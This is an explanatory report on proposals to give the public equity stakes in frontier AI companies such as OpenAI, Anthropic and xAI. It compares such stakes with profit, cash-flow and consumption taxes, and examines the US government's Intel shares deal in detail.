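# Public Equity Stakes in Frontier AI Companies as a Route to Shared Ownership

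## What a share gives its owner, and who owns the frontier AI companies now

A public equity stake is a block of a company's shares that a government or public fund holds on behalf of citizens. Several proposals would give the public such stakes in frontier AI companies, the firms, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, that develop the most capable general AI models. The proposals respond to a worry that a few companies may come to earn much of what people now earn by working. Part ownership would give the public a claim on those earnings, which a fund could pay out as a citizen dividend, a regular, equal cash payment to every citizen or resident. The idea entered politics in 2026, when OpenAI proposed a national fund and Senator Bernie Sanders put forward a bill to collect shares from AI companies as a tax.

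### The three parts of a share

Shares divide the ownership of a company into units, so someone who holds 10 of a company's 1,000 shares owns 1 percent of it. The company first pays its workers, suppliers, lenders and taxes, and the shareholders own whatever remains. This may be nothing in a bad year and a great deal in a very good one, because wages and interest are mostly fixed in advance. Shareholders do not owe the company's debts and can lose only what they paid for their shares.

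An ordinary share gives its owner three rights. One is a claim on part of any profits the company pays out. The directors decide how much profit to distribute as dividends, and they may distribute none. If a company earns $10 billion and spends it all on data centres, the owner of 1 percent of its shares receives nothing that year. Young and fast-growing companies usually reinvest their profits instead of paying dividends.

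The owner can also sell the share. Its price depends on what buyers expect the company to earn, so a company that has never paid a dividend can still be worth a trillion dollars. But the owner can't spend a rise in price without selling shares or borrowing against them. If a fund set up to pay citizens promises never to sell its shares, it can spend only the dividends, however high the price goes.

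The last right is the vote. Shareholders elect the directors and approve large decisions such as mergers, normally with one vote for each share.

Company law allows different people to hold these rights. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has three classes of shares, which carry one vote, ten votes and no votes each. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of the ten-vote shares, so they have a majority of the votes while owning a far smaller part of the company's value. In an index fund, the saver gets the money while the fund's manager usually casts the votes. A golden share gives its holder a veto over specified decisions, whatever the share is worth. A government could therefore take a claim on an AI company's profits without any say in how the company behaves, or take a veto that earns it nothing. A public fund can also divide the rights, with citizens receiving the payments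 and officials casting the votes.

### Dilution, and three more terms

When a company issues new shares to other investors, an existing shareholder's percentage stake falls. This is called dilution. Suppose a company has 100 shares and a public fund owns 10 of them. If the company issues 25 new shares to an investor, the fund still has its 10 shares, but there are now 125 in total, so its stake falls from 10 percent to 8.

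Whether the fund also loses money depends on what the investor paid. At $10 a share, the company takes in $250 and is worth $1,250, and the fund's 8 percent is worth $100, as before. At $5 a share, the company takes in $125, each share is then worth $9, and the fund has $90. If the company gives the new shares away, each share is worth $8, the fund has $80, and the investor has $200 that previously belonged to the earlier owners. The fund's share of the votes falls to 8 percent in every case.

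A public stake of 5 percent will shrink if the company keeps raising money by selling shares, unless the fund buys its part of each new issue or has a contract that protects it. When a company creates new shares and gives them to the public for nothing, its existing shareholders bear the cost, while the company's bank balance does not change.

Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the general public, shows how a large offering dilutes existing owners. In its pricing announcement of 18 November, Anthropic (2026) offered 980 million shares at $83 each. The company was selling about 956 million of them, for roughly $79 billion before fees. Existing shareholders were selling the other 24 million or so, which dilutes nobody because those shares already existed. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported that the price valued the whole company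 at $1.5 trillion. That implies about 18 billion shares, so someone who owned 10 percent of Anthropic before the offering would own about 9.5 percent after it.

The banks that managed the sale also received a 30-day option to buy up to 147 million more shares. This option resembles a short-lived warrant, which is a right to obtain shares later at a set price or when a set condition is met. A company spends no cash when it grants a warrant, so warrants are convenient to give a government in return for help. A warrant dilutes the other owners only if the holder uses it.

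Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The purpose constrains the directors, at least on paper, but it gives the public no shares and no right to any money. By contrast, a sovereign wealth fund, which is a state-owned fund that invests in shares and other assets, owns what it buys like any other investor.

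### Who owns the companies

Two of the four main American developers came to the stock market in 2026. The first was SpaceX, the rocket company that now contains Elon Musk's AI company xAI. It sold 555,555,555 shares at $135 each in June, according to Space Daily's *SpaceX raises a record $75 billion in its Nasdaq debut* (2026). The company said it would use some of the money for AI computing, and Musk kept control. The shares opened 11 percent higher, valuing the company at $1.96 trillion, according to WTOP News' *SpaceX stock soars in debut and makes Elon Musk the first trillionaire* (2026). In August, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX stake valued at nearly $907 billion after IPO* (Chowdhury, 2026) put his holding at 48.4 percent, though Musk said he would not fully own some of those shares until vesting conditions were met. A 48.4 percent stake worth nearly $907 billion implies that the whole company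 was worth a little under $1.9 trillion.

OpenAI is taking longer to go public. In June it filed confidentially for an offering (Wheatley 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*), but by 1 December it had moved the expected date to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*. Until then, private deals set its valuation. Deutscher (2026) reported the most recent valuation in early November, in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*.

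OpenAI's private valuation of $1.25 trillion is the price investors agreed for a small block of shares, less than 1 percent of the company, multiplied by the total number of shares. Nobody has offered that much for the whole company. In September OpenAI had hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, and EconoTimes reported that it cut both targets when investors showed less interest than it expected. Valuations still rose steeply over the year. In mid-2026 OpenAI was valued at $852 billion and Anthropic at $965 billion.

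| Company | Main owners | Latest valuation found | Listed on a stock exchange? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft, the OpenAI Foundation (a nonprofit), employees, other investors | $1.25 trillion in November 2026, per Deutscher | No; offering expected in the first half of 2027 |
| Anthropic | Founders, employees, Google, Amazon, other investors | $1.5 trillion at the offer price of 18 November 2026, per Oreskovic | Yes, on Nasdaq from 19 November 2026 |
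| xAI, inside SpaceX | Elon Musk (48.4 percent in August 2026), other investors | $1.96 trillion at the first trade on 12 June 2026, per WTOP News | Yes, on Nasdaq since 12 June 2026 |
| Google DeepMind, inside Alphabet | Investment funds and other shareholders; the founders hold most votes | Passed $4 trillion in January 2026 | Yes, on Nasdaq since 2004 |

After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 percent of the new company and the OpenAI Foundation about 26 percent. OpenAI has since sold new shares, so holders who did not buy more now have smaller percentages. Other investors in OpenAI and Anthropic include venture capital firms and some foreign state funds.

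The last two rows differ from the first two because nobody can buy shares in Google DeepMind or xAI alone. A fund that wanted a stake in DeepMind would have to buy shares in Alphabet, which also has a huge advertising business. A fund that bought into xAI would also own part of a rocket and satellite business. Either stake would pay off if AI profits arrived, but its value would also depend on these other businesses.

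So far, the listings have put only a small part of each company in public hands. Going by the prices and valuations above, SpaceX sold about 4 percent of the company in June, and Anthropic's offering covered a little over 5 percent. Early shareholders will probably sell more over time, but Anthropic's founders and a trust keep control whatever the new shareholders want. Anyone with a brokerage account and some savings can now buy a share of Anthropic or SpaceX, and pension and index funds can buy on behalf of their members.

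### Who owns shares at all

How far that access spreads ownership depends on who has savings to invest, and in the United States those savings are very unequally distributed. The Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, estimates the distribution every quarter by combining national totals with a detailed household survey held every three years. In the second quarter of 2026, the richest 1 percent of households held 50.9 percent of household-owned shares and mutual funds, worth nearly $33 trillion, according to International Business Times' *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs* (2026). Liverance's *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead* (2026) reports from the same data that the richest tenth held 88 percent and the next four tenths 11 percent. The bottom half held 0.6 percent, or roughly $0.4 trillion.

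These figures slightly overstate the gap because they leave out pensions and retirement accounts, where most middle-income Americans keep their shares. Liverance gave a figure of about 82 percent for the top tenth once retirement accounts are counted, which the news site 24/7 Wall St. calculated from the Fed's 2025 survey.

The number of shareholders can also be misleading, because most American families own shares but most of those families have very little money in them. *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025* (Beren, 2026) reports that 56 percent of families in the 2025 survey had some money in shares, either directly or through funds and retirement accounts. Only 19 percent held shares of individual companies in their own name. Among those direct owners, the median holding was $30,000 and the average was $524,300, because a small number of enormous portfolios pull up the average.

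Households between the 50th and 90th percentiles of wealth own a smaller share of corporate equities and mutual fund shares than they did in 1989. Their share rose from 17.2 percent that year to a peak of 21.2 percent in 2002, then fell to 11.6 percent by early 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares*. The bottom half has never held much. Its share was 1.1 percent in the first quarter, according to a Federal Reserve series from the June 2026 release. The later figure of 0.6 percent comes from a different release, so the difference is not evidence of a collapse within three months.

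Stock market gains reach families in proportion to the shares they already own. In the second quarter of 2026, household stock holdings rose by $10.7 trillion, which Liverance equated to 45 percent of Americans' annual disposable income. A family with no shares got none of that gain, though prices can fall as fast as they rise, and it would avoid those losses too.

### If income moves from wages to capital

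Most households live on wages, so who owns shares matters less to them than it otherwise might. Proposals for public stakes start from the possibility that this will change.

Suppose workers receive $60 of every $100 of income in an economy as pay, and the owners of capital receive $40 as profit, interest and rent. If AI systems took over much of the work and the split became $30 and $70, workers' share would halve, but they would not necessarily be poorer. If total income doubled in the meantime, their pay would still add up to $60, and if it tripled, they would have $90. The rest of the growth would go to owners. If the additional profits were distributed in the same way as shares now held outside retirement accounts, the top tenth of households would collect $88 of every $100 that reached American households, and the bottom half would collect 60 cents.

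Each step in this argument might not happen. AI might raise the pay of the people who use it, and wages could then hold their share of income. Competition between AI companies might lower prices so much that customers get most of the benefit, or the profits might go to chip makers and landowners. Shares in OpenAI or Anthropic would then protect a household poorly even if its wages fell. The proposals rest on a narrower claim that if income moves from wages to capital, and the same people continue to own the capital, people who own none will lose their share of what the economy produces. They could not easily buy capital later, because most people save out of their wages. A public stake would give these households some capital without requiring them to save first.

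## Why own shares instead of taxing profits

Governments already collect part of company profits through corporate tax, so anyone who proposes a public stake has to explain what shares would add. The idea of paying citizens from publicly owned capital long predates AI, and its early supporters saw it as a remedy for inequality in general.

### From Meade's social dividend to an American fund

The British economist and Nobel laureate James Meade wanted the state to own a large amount of property and pay part of the income to citizens as a "social dividend". He doubted that higher income taxes and better social services would do enough for equality. Van Trier's *From James Meade's 'Social Dividend' to 'State Bonus'* traces the idea to a 1935 paper on economic policy for a future Labour government, which was not published until 1988. Meade returned to the idea throughout his career.

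Meade wanted the state to acquire property through taxes on private capital, so that it would owe nothing in return. If a government instead buys a company by giving its owners government bonds, it receives the profits but pays much of them back to the same people as interest. In a 1936 textbook, Meade suggested paying the dividend equally to every member of the community.

By 1965 Meade had made automation part of his argument. He asked what people would do if an hour's work produced an enormous amount but nearly all of it went to a few property owners. He preferred spreading private property widely among citizens to setting a high minimum wage or taxing the rich to subsidise the poor. He also considered having the state own property and share out the profits. Under either form of ownership, every citizen would receive a roughly equal part of the income from property.

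*James Meade, public ownership, and the idea of a citizens' trust* (O'Neill and White, 2019) describes Meade as somewhat sceptical of the state managing companies but in favour of it owning a significant share of productive assets. Meade called this "Topsy Turvy Nationalization", according to openDemocracy.

Matt Bruenig's *Social Wealth Fund for America* (2018) developed a similar idea into a plan for the United States. A state-owned company would manage a broad portfolio, and every adult citizen would hold one share in the fund, which they could never sell. To start the fund, Bruenig suggested a one-time tax of 3 percent of the stock market value of American companies, payable in cash or new shares. At late 2017 prices, the tax would have raised about $1 trillion. Bruenig was concerned about the concentration of all kinds of wealth, and the plan did not single out technology companies.

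AI developers later took up the idea. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) matched nine groups of policies to milder or more severe disruption. Sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI were among the options for the most severe scenarios, along with a value-added tax and a low-rate tax on business wealth. Anthropic added that these were not necessarily its own positions. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) also arranges policies by severity, with separate recommendations for unemployment of 5 percent, 10 percent and an "unprecedented" level. Fortune (2026) reported that sovereign wealth models and equity sharing appeared at the unprecedented level. US unemployment was 4.3 percent at the time.

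### A profits tax as a share without votes

A tax on profits works rather like a non-voting stake. The US federal government receives 21 percent of a company's taxable profit, so its income rises and falls with the company's success, but the tax gives it no say in how the company behaves. *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* (Avi-Yonah, 2026) recounts the economist Dean Baker's argument that the corporate tax amounts to a partnership. The government takes part of the profit in good years, and after a bad year it lets the company deduct the loss from later profits.

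A donated stake differs from a cash-flow tax because the public doesn't help pay for the investment. Suppose a company spends 100 on a data centre that will bring in income with a present value of 150, which is what the future income is worth today after allowing for delay and risk. Under a 20 percent cash-flow tax, the company deducts its spending at once and the government refunds the tax value of any loss. The government pays the company 20 when it builds the data centre and later collects 30 on the income. Its net gain is 10, or 20 percent of the surplus of 50. If the company had instead donated 20 percent of its shares to a public fund, the fund would own 20 percent of the 150, or 30.

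Now suppose the data centre brings in only 80. The government still pays out 20 at the start, collects 16, and loses 4. The public fund has 16, even though the project lost money.

The share is worth 20 more than the tax in both cases because its owner gets part of the capital that others invested as well as part of any surplus. If C is the cost of the project, R the present value of its income and t the public's percentage, the tax yields t × (R − C) and the donated share yields t × R. The difference is t × C, a levy on capital already invested. A fund that paid its fifth of the cost would gain the same net amount as the tax authority.

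| Present value of income from an investment of 100 | 20% cash-flow tax with full refunds | 20% tax with no refunds | 20% share, donated | 20% share, bought for 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 80 | −4 | 0 | 16 | −4 |

Existing owners bear the cost of the extra 20, and their response depends on when they learn of it. If the data centre is already running, they can't take the investment back. But if investors know in advance that they must hand over a fifth of the shares for nothing, they will need income of 125 to recover their 100. Projects worth between 100 and 125 would not go ahead, although they would produce more than they cost. A cash-flow tax with refunds stops none of these projects, since investors still break even at 100. An essay from the Hoover Institution, a Stanford University think tank, makes the related objection to AI wealth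 funds that Norway built its fund on oil, whereas the value of AI companies depends on people continuing to invest and invent.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, make the same point by dividing profit into two parts. The normal return is the minimum investors need to make an investment worthwhile, given its risk. Anything above that is a rent, which a government can tax heavily without discouraging investment, because investors would have gone ahead for less. They find that an unexpected one-time levy on existing capital does less damage than a continuing tax on the normal return. They still consider the levy impractical, because owners would see it as expropriation and a government that had imposed one could do so again.

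A law that takes shares without payment is a levy of this kind. Korinek and Lockwood write favourably about governments using tax revenue to buy ownership stakes, so their argument gives more support to a fund that buys shares than to one that receives them free.

A drawback of buying shares is that the public pays full price. Bruenig suggested that the government could borrow the money. Between 1990 and 2017, shares in large American companies returned an average of 11.3 percent a year, while one-year government debt cost 3.17 percent. But much of that gap compensates investors for the risk that shares will fall sharply. Measured in present value, as in the table, buying shares at a fair price gains the public nothing on average, though a particular purchase may turn out well.

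Real corporate taxes differ from the cash-flow tax because governments seldom refund losses in cash. A company usually carries a loss forward and deducts it from later profits, but the deduction is worthless if those profits never come. This makes the tax heavier on risky ventures. If an investment of 100 is equally likely to bring in 150 or 80, the average surplus is 15. A 20 percent tax with refunds takes 3 of that on average, while one without refunds takes 5, a third of the surplus. Diversified companies are less affected. Alphabet can deduct the cost of AI research from its advertising profits, whereas a developer with no other business has to wait until it makes a profit.

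Taxing only rents is hard because, as Korinek and Lockwood warn, a very high return may be a reward for risk that looks like a rent afterwards. Someone who backs ten AI companies and expects nine to fail needs a very high return on the tenth. If the government taxes that return as a windfall but does not share the losses on the other nine, investing in the ten companies may no longer be worthwhile.

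### Profits that have not arrived

A profits tax would raise nothing this year from a company that is worth $1 trillion but makes no profit, while a 5 percent stake in it would be worth $50 billion immediately. Senator Sanders described his plan as a tax on something "far more valuable" than profits, the companies' stock, according to Thomson Reuters. His bill would require a one-time transfer of half of certain AI companies' equity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms*. *Sharing the Algorithm*, by the law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz, had already proposed a one-time tax that AI companies would pay in shares.

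That $50 billion is an estimate of future profits, however, and a profits tax would reach the same profits when they were earned. Investors also allow for corporate tax when they price shares. The public gets the money early only if it sells its shares, and then the buyers bear the loss if profits disappoint. A fund that keeps its shares has to wait for the profits, as a tax authority does.

Avi-Yonah points out that AI companies do not typically pay dividends, so a government that wanted revenue from its stake would have to keep selling shares and might eventually have none. He sees problems with two ways around this. The government could use a golden share to force the company to pay a dividend, but that would go well beyond an ordinary shareholder's rights. Or it could collect new shares every year, but that could in time dilute the private owners to nothing.

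Bearer-Friend and Polcz, in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, reply that a fund with a stake as large as 50 percent could sell shares regularly without losing much influence, and could also support government borrowing. A fund that starts with half of a company and sells 4 percent of its holding each year still owns about a third after ten years, and that third may be worth more than the original half if the company has grown. But the fund does lose influence as it sells, and if the government borrows against the shares and their price collapses, the public still owes the debt.

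### Accounting and profit shifting

Shares have a clearer advantage over a profits tax when companies can manipulate the profits they report. Baker, in *Trump Has the Grain of a Good Idea with His Intel Extortion*, notes that the United States has a 21 percent corporate tax rate but collects less than 17 percent of profits, and collected only 12 percent in 2019. He blames an industry of accountants and lawyers who design ways to avoid tax. Baker would replace the tax with non-voting shares equal to 21 percent of each company's stock. The government would then receive the same amount per share as other shareholders. If a company were bought for $400 billion, for example, the government would receive $84 billion. The Washington Post opinion article *How Trump’s Sovereign Wealth Fund Could Solve a Tax Problem* (2025) also proposes replacing the corporate income tax with non-voting shares, which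 companies would issue to a sovereign wealth fund.

Companies that want a high share price have to show investors large profits, and under Baker's scheme they would gain nothing by reporting lower profits to the tax authority. This would remove much wasteful tax planning. The scheme would not recover the whole gap between 17 and 21 percent, because Congress created some of the deductions deliberately. For example, one contributor to Anthropic's 2025 paper noted that businesses can write off AI systems immediately.

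Shares also do not protect the public when profits leave the company before reaching shareholders. A controlling founder could have the company overpay for services from another business the founder owns. Baker acknowledges this when he says the government would get its part unless managers cheated all the shareholders. Other investors would have reason to sue, which helps the public fund, but a small shareholder may have little power to stop the practice.

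Baker also concedes that governments would still have to divide a multinational's profits among countries. Shares could make this harder, because an American fund with 21 percent of a company would have a claim on its profits worldwide, including those from sales in Europe and Asia. If five countries each demanded 21 percent of the shares, together they would be demanding more than the whole company. Baker would divide the claims in proportion to sales in each country.

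Governments could apply the same rule to ordinary taxes. Anthropic's paper included proposals by the tax scholar David Gamage to tax companies according to where their customers are and to treat a multinational and its subsidiaries as a single business. Gamage also proposed a low annual tax on business wealth alongside the income tax, since companies that understate their income would still owe tax on their value. For a listed company such as Alphabet, that value can be read from the stock market every trading day. A wealth tax paid in cash would capture much of the benefit that Baker wants from shares, without government ownership.

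### When AI replaces workers

Most modern tax systems depend heavily on wages, which is a weakness if income moves from workers to owners. Korinek and Lockwood calculate the most that a government could raise by taxing labour. Let α be the share of income that goes to capital, and let ε measure how strongly people change their hours of work when their take-home pay changes. The maximum revenue, as a fraction of the economy's output, is

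(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

If ε is 0.5, for illustration, the maximum revenue is 46 percent of output when capital receives 40 percent of income, and 26 percent when capital receives 70 percent. It approaches zero as capital's share approaches 100 percent. These are theoretical ceilings, far above what the United States collects. Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge that labour taxes could still raise more money than before if AI made the economy much larger.

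Shares would tend to pay well when wage earners are hurt, so Korinek and Lockwood describe public equity as insurance. The returns are modest if AI stalls, but they probably rise if AI transforms the economy, just as revenue from wages weakens. The insurance works best against surprises, because a fund that buys at the market price has already paid for the profits that investors expect. It earns an unusually high return only if AI proves more profitable than they thought.

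Like shares, a profits tax would bring in more as profits grew, so shares have a clear advantage here over taxes on wages but a much smaller one over taxes on profits. Korinek and Lockwood note that effective tax rates on capital are currently relatively low, which makes shares more useful as insurance, but a government could raise those rates instead.

Korinek and Lockwood's first recommendation for an economy with little paid work is a consumption tax. A permanent 25 percent consumption tax has the same effect as a 20 percent tax on wages plus a one-time 20 percent levy on existing wealth, because $25 of every $125 people spend goes to the government. Like the donated share in the worked example, the tax takes part of the capital that people already own. But it applies to all wealth when the owners spend it, so the government does not need to know which companies made them rich. Korinek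 and Lockwood estimate that a rate of about 37.5 percent would raise as much as all current American taxes.

A consumption tax fails if a few owners, or AI systems acting for them, reinvest nearly everything and spend almost nothing. Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI capital directly in that case, which they place further in the future. In their simple model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly estimated at about 4 percent. A higher tax rate would let people consume more now but leave less capital to grow. They list sovereign wealth funds as an earlier step, to be taken before wages lose their importance.

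Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, is less worried about the tax system. Most rich countries already tax consumption, and most countries tax dividends, interest, capital gains and corporate profits, whatever the theory recommends. Weinzierl thinks countries tax these forms of capital income partly because doing so makes the economic system seem legitimate, a benefit that may far outweigh some lost investment. He expects the displacement of workers to be a harder problem than revenue. Korinek and Lockwood accept that current tax systems are in some ways fairly well prepared for AI. If Weinzierl is right, governments could share the gains from AI largely by raising taxes they already know how to collect.

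### Which is easier to undo

Congress can cut a tax whenever it has the votes. In 2017 it lowered the federal corporate rate from 35 to 21 percent, and companies kept the difference. Selling a public fund's shares benefits companies less than a tax cut does, because the public keeps the proceeds. A government would have to give the shares back to fully restore the previous owners' position.

But a new government can easily stop a fund from growing. In 1984 Sweden began using a small tax on excess profits to buy company shares for regional funds, as Bruenig recounts. The programme had acquired 7 percent of Swedish company stock by 1991, when a conservative government came to power and halted it.

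The Hoover essay gives Social Security as an American example. The Social Security Act of 1935 planned for a large reserve of payroll-tax money, but within four years Congress had largely abandoned the plan and moved towards paying pensions out of current taxes. The essay warns that an AI fund would face similar demands in a recession or a war. The parallel is loose, because by law the Social Security reserve could hold only government bonds. The episode also weakens the case for shares in another way, because Social Security has kept paying pensions from taxes without the planned reserve.

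Regular payments may protect a programme better than its legal form. Alaska's oil-financed fund pays residents a yearly dividend, and Bruenig cites a survey there in which 64 percent preferred a new state income tax to smaller dividends. People who receive a cheque have a reason to defend it, and this would also be true if taxes funded the cheque. The legal form still matters when a company and a president agree on a stake between themselves. Bearer-Friend and Polcz warn that the same administration or a later one could unwind such a contract without giving the public a say.

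### What taxes do better

A profits tax applies to whichever company earns the profits. Suppose competition keeps the price of AI models low, and an insurance company uses them to replace most of its claims staff. The insurer earns the extra profit and the government taxes it, but a fund that owns shares only in OpenAI and Anthropic gets nothing. A broader fund would solve this. Gardels writes in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* that OpenAI's proposed Public Wealth Fund could own shares in both AI developers and the companies that adopt their products. But the wider the fund's holdings, the less it depends on AI companies and the closer it comes to Bruenig's plan to own part of the whole market.

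Taxing profits also doesn't require the government to guess which companies will succeed. If a new developer drives an established one out of business, the government can tax the new company's profits, while a fund that held only the old one has lost everything. That loss matters less if the shares were free, but it would be serious if the government had given up tax revenue for them, as Baker proposes, or had promised citizens payments that depended on them. Avi-Yonah plays down the danger because a government need not sell at a loss, but waiting helps only if the price recovers, and shares in a bankrupt company usually end up worthless.

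Taxes give the government no votes in a company, which critics of public stakes see as an advantage. The American Action Forum, a policy institute, argues that putting the government in the boardroom would create perverse incentives and slow innovation. Avi-Yonah says voters might blame a government that part-owned an AI company for harm the company caused. Non-voting shares would address much of the Forum's objection, but some supporters of public ownership would not accept them. Bruenig calls abstaining from shareholder votes a serious mistake because it would leave the richest shareholders in control, and Avi-Yonah sees the power to regulate as the main attraction of a stake.

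A government can also both tax a company's profits and own shares in it. If the company earns $100 of taxable profit and pays 21 percent in tax, $79 remains for shareholders, and a public fund with a 20 percent stake has a claim on $15.80 of it. The public's total claim is $36.80. But if the government collects another $1 in tax, the fund's claim falls by 20 cents, so the public gains only 80 cents.

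## Shares taken in exchange for public money: Intel and other US federal stakes

The US government already has stakes or rights to stakes in dozens of companies, usually obtained as a condition of grants, loans or other public help. The largest holding is in Intel, a chip maker that had fallen behind in supplying AI data centres. Intel does not develop frontier AI models, but its deal shows in detail how a government can exchange public money for shares, and how much more would have to happen before anyone received a payment from them.

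### How the Intel deal worked

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised nearly $53 billion of federal money for the chip industry. Intel had won grants under the act, but by August 2025 the government had not yet paid most of them. On 22 August the Commerce Department agreed to release the money in exchange for Intel shares. The terms appear in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to the stock market regulator. The money came from two programmes, and the price per share differed slightly between them.

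| Source of the money | Amount | Shares | Price per share | When Commerce gets the shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel's main CHIPS grant agreement | $5.695 billion | 274.6 million | $20.74 | At closing, as the money arrives |
| Secure Enclave, a Pentagon chip programme | $3.175 billion | 158.7 million | $20.00 | In stages, as Intel receives the money |
| Total | $8.870 billion | 433.3 million | $20.47 on average | |

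In its announcement, Intel (2025) gave the average price of $20.47 and put the stake at 9.9 percent of the company.

A third party holds the Secure Enclave shares in escrow until Intel receives the corresponding funds. If some of the money never arrives, for whatever reason, Commerce still gets half of the remaining shares for free and Intel cancels the other half. If the government paid nothing under the programme, it would receive about 79 million shares.

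Commerce also received warrants to buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each within five years. It can use them only if Intel's stake in its foundry business, the factories that make chips for other companies, falls below 51 percent. If Intel sold the foundry when its shares were at $59.70, the government could pay $4.8 billion for shares worth $14.4 billion, at the expense of Intel's other shareholders. The warrants are mainly a penalty to discourage Intel from selling its factories. If Intel keeps the factories, the warrants expire and the public gets nothing from the warrants.

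The government has no seat on Intel's board and no special right to information. Before the deal, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the stake would carry no voting or governance rights, according to Michigan Public's *Intel will give the U.S. government a 10% stake, Trump says* (2025). The shares do carry votes, but the Commerce Department promised to cast them for the board's nominees and proposals. It can vote as it likes on a few matters, such as proposals to end Intel's relationship with the government or break the agreement.

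This arrangement strengthens Intel's board. If every shareholder votes and 9.9 percent of the votes automatically support the board, its opponents need about 55.5 percent of the remaining votes to defeat it. Intel acknowledged in the filing that other shareholders would lose influence.

### What each side gave up

On the day of the deal, President Trump announced that the United States had paid nothing for shares worth about $11 billion. That is right if Intel was going to receive the $8.9 billion in grants anyway, because the shares then cost the public nothing extra and Intel's existing owners paid for them through dilution. But if the government could have kept the money, the public bought the shares for $8.9 billion, roughly $2 billion below their market value.

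The government also gave up some rights in exchange for its shares. It released Intel from most of its obligations under the main grant agreement. *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the deal removed the clawback and profit-sharing terms on an earlier $2.2 billion grant, which had let the government recover money or share in Intel's profits under certain conditions.

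Intel's directors approved the exchange two days after the board's minutes described the proposed terms as unattractive (Stan, 2026, *‘Rejection will have consequences’*). Court documents in a shareholder lawsuit include notes of a call in which David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, warned Intel's chief financial officer against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation" (Stan, 2026). Earlier in the month the deal was approved, Trump had called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to China.

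The shareholder, Richard Paisner, alleges that the board gave in to extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the directors negotiated and won better terms, including immediate release of the grants. A judge is due to hear the case on 10 December 2026. The notes come from Intel's side of the conversation, and *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) says the full meeting notes remain sealed at Intel's request. Even so, a company waiting for billions of dollars from the government had less freedom to refuse than an ordinary seller of shares.

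### The legal basis

Lutnick defended the deal by saying that the Biden administration had committed the money and the Trump administration would deliver it and get equity in return. By this reasoning, shares are one more condition that Commerce can attach to a CHIPS grant. Intel also consented, and on 27 August it signed an amendment to its original grant agreement to put the deal into effect (Intel, 2025).

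One objection, which Primack notes, is that Congress meant these grants to help chip makers without diluting their owners. Another is that Congress explicitly authorises agencies to own equity when it wants them to. In 2018 it let the Development Finance Corporation (DFC), a federal agency that finances projects abroad, buy minority stakes. Roytburg found that, of the four agencies holding stakes, only the DFC had clear statutory authority to do so. The administration relied instead on existing powers at the departments of Energy, Commerce and Defense, according to Henagan's *How Outdated Budget Rules Are Holding Back American Industrial Policy* (2026).

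Intel warned its investors that Congress, the courts or a later administration could decide that the deal was "unauthorized, void or voidable". It added that Commerce could change the terms on its own to comply with new federal law, and that no other part of the government had promised to support the agreement. Some Republicans in Congress have moved to write equity stakes into statute, according to the Cato Institute (2026), a free-market think tank that opposes the idea. Such a law could settle whether future deals are lawful. Until Congress or a court settles whether the Intel deal is valid, the government's title to the shares will be uncertain, and so would any programme of payments that depended on them.

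### What the stake is worth, and who has received it

Intel's shares traded at $59.70 at midday on 4 December 2026, according to International Business Times' *Intel Stock Falls More Than 5% as Chip Sell-Off Erases Thursday Gains* (2026). At that price the full 433.3 million shares are worth $25.9 billion. Subtracting the $8.9 billion of grants leaves a paper gain of $17.0 billion, or about $50 for each of roughly 342 million US residents.

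The gain has changed a lot within a few months. At $120 a share, a price reported in June, it was about $43 billion, or $126 per person. *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026) gives the record close later that month and the price after the autumn fall.

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Value of all 433.3 million shares | Paper gain | Gain per US resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
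| 22 June (record close) | $140.94 | $61.1 billion | $52.2 billion | $153 |
| 6 November | $56.28 | $24.4 billion | $15.5 billion | $45 |
| 4 December (midday) | $59.70 | $25.9 billion | $17.0 billion | $50 |

On 2 July Trump told CNBC that he thought the government had made "60 or $70 billion in eight months". The gain did not reach that level at any day's close, even the June record.

The $17 billion is a high estimate because it includes the shares in escrow. Roytburg reported in July that about a third of the stake was still in escrow. The shares due at closing are worth $16.4 billion today, which is $10.7 billion more than the money exchanged for them, or $31 per resident.

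Most of the gain comes from a rise in Intel's share price that would have benefited anyone who bought in August 2025. The discount the government received accounts for about $2 billion. The chip designer Nvidia paid $23.28 a share for its own Intel stake in a deal that closed in December 2025, and by November 2026 its $5 billion investment was worth about $12 billion. The government could have lost money on its stake if Intel had continued to decline.

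Intel suspended its dividend in 2024, so the stake produces no income and Commerce would have to sell to get cash. In September 2025, Intel registered the securities for resale by Commerce (Intel, 2025). The agreement barred Commerce from selling for the first year and afterwards allows only broadly syndicated offerings, in which a group of banks sells the shares to many investors. If the deal closed on schedule, the bar ended in late August 2026, two months after the record price. Phillips still counted the whole stake in November.

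None of the gain has reached citizens, and no fund is set up to receive the proceeds for them. Federal law requires officials who receive money for the government to deposit it in the Treasury unless Congress has provided otherwise. The proceeds would then help pay for ordinary spending or reduce borrowing, and Congress would have to pass a law to send any of the money to households.

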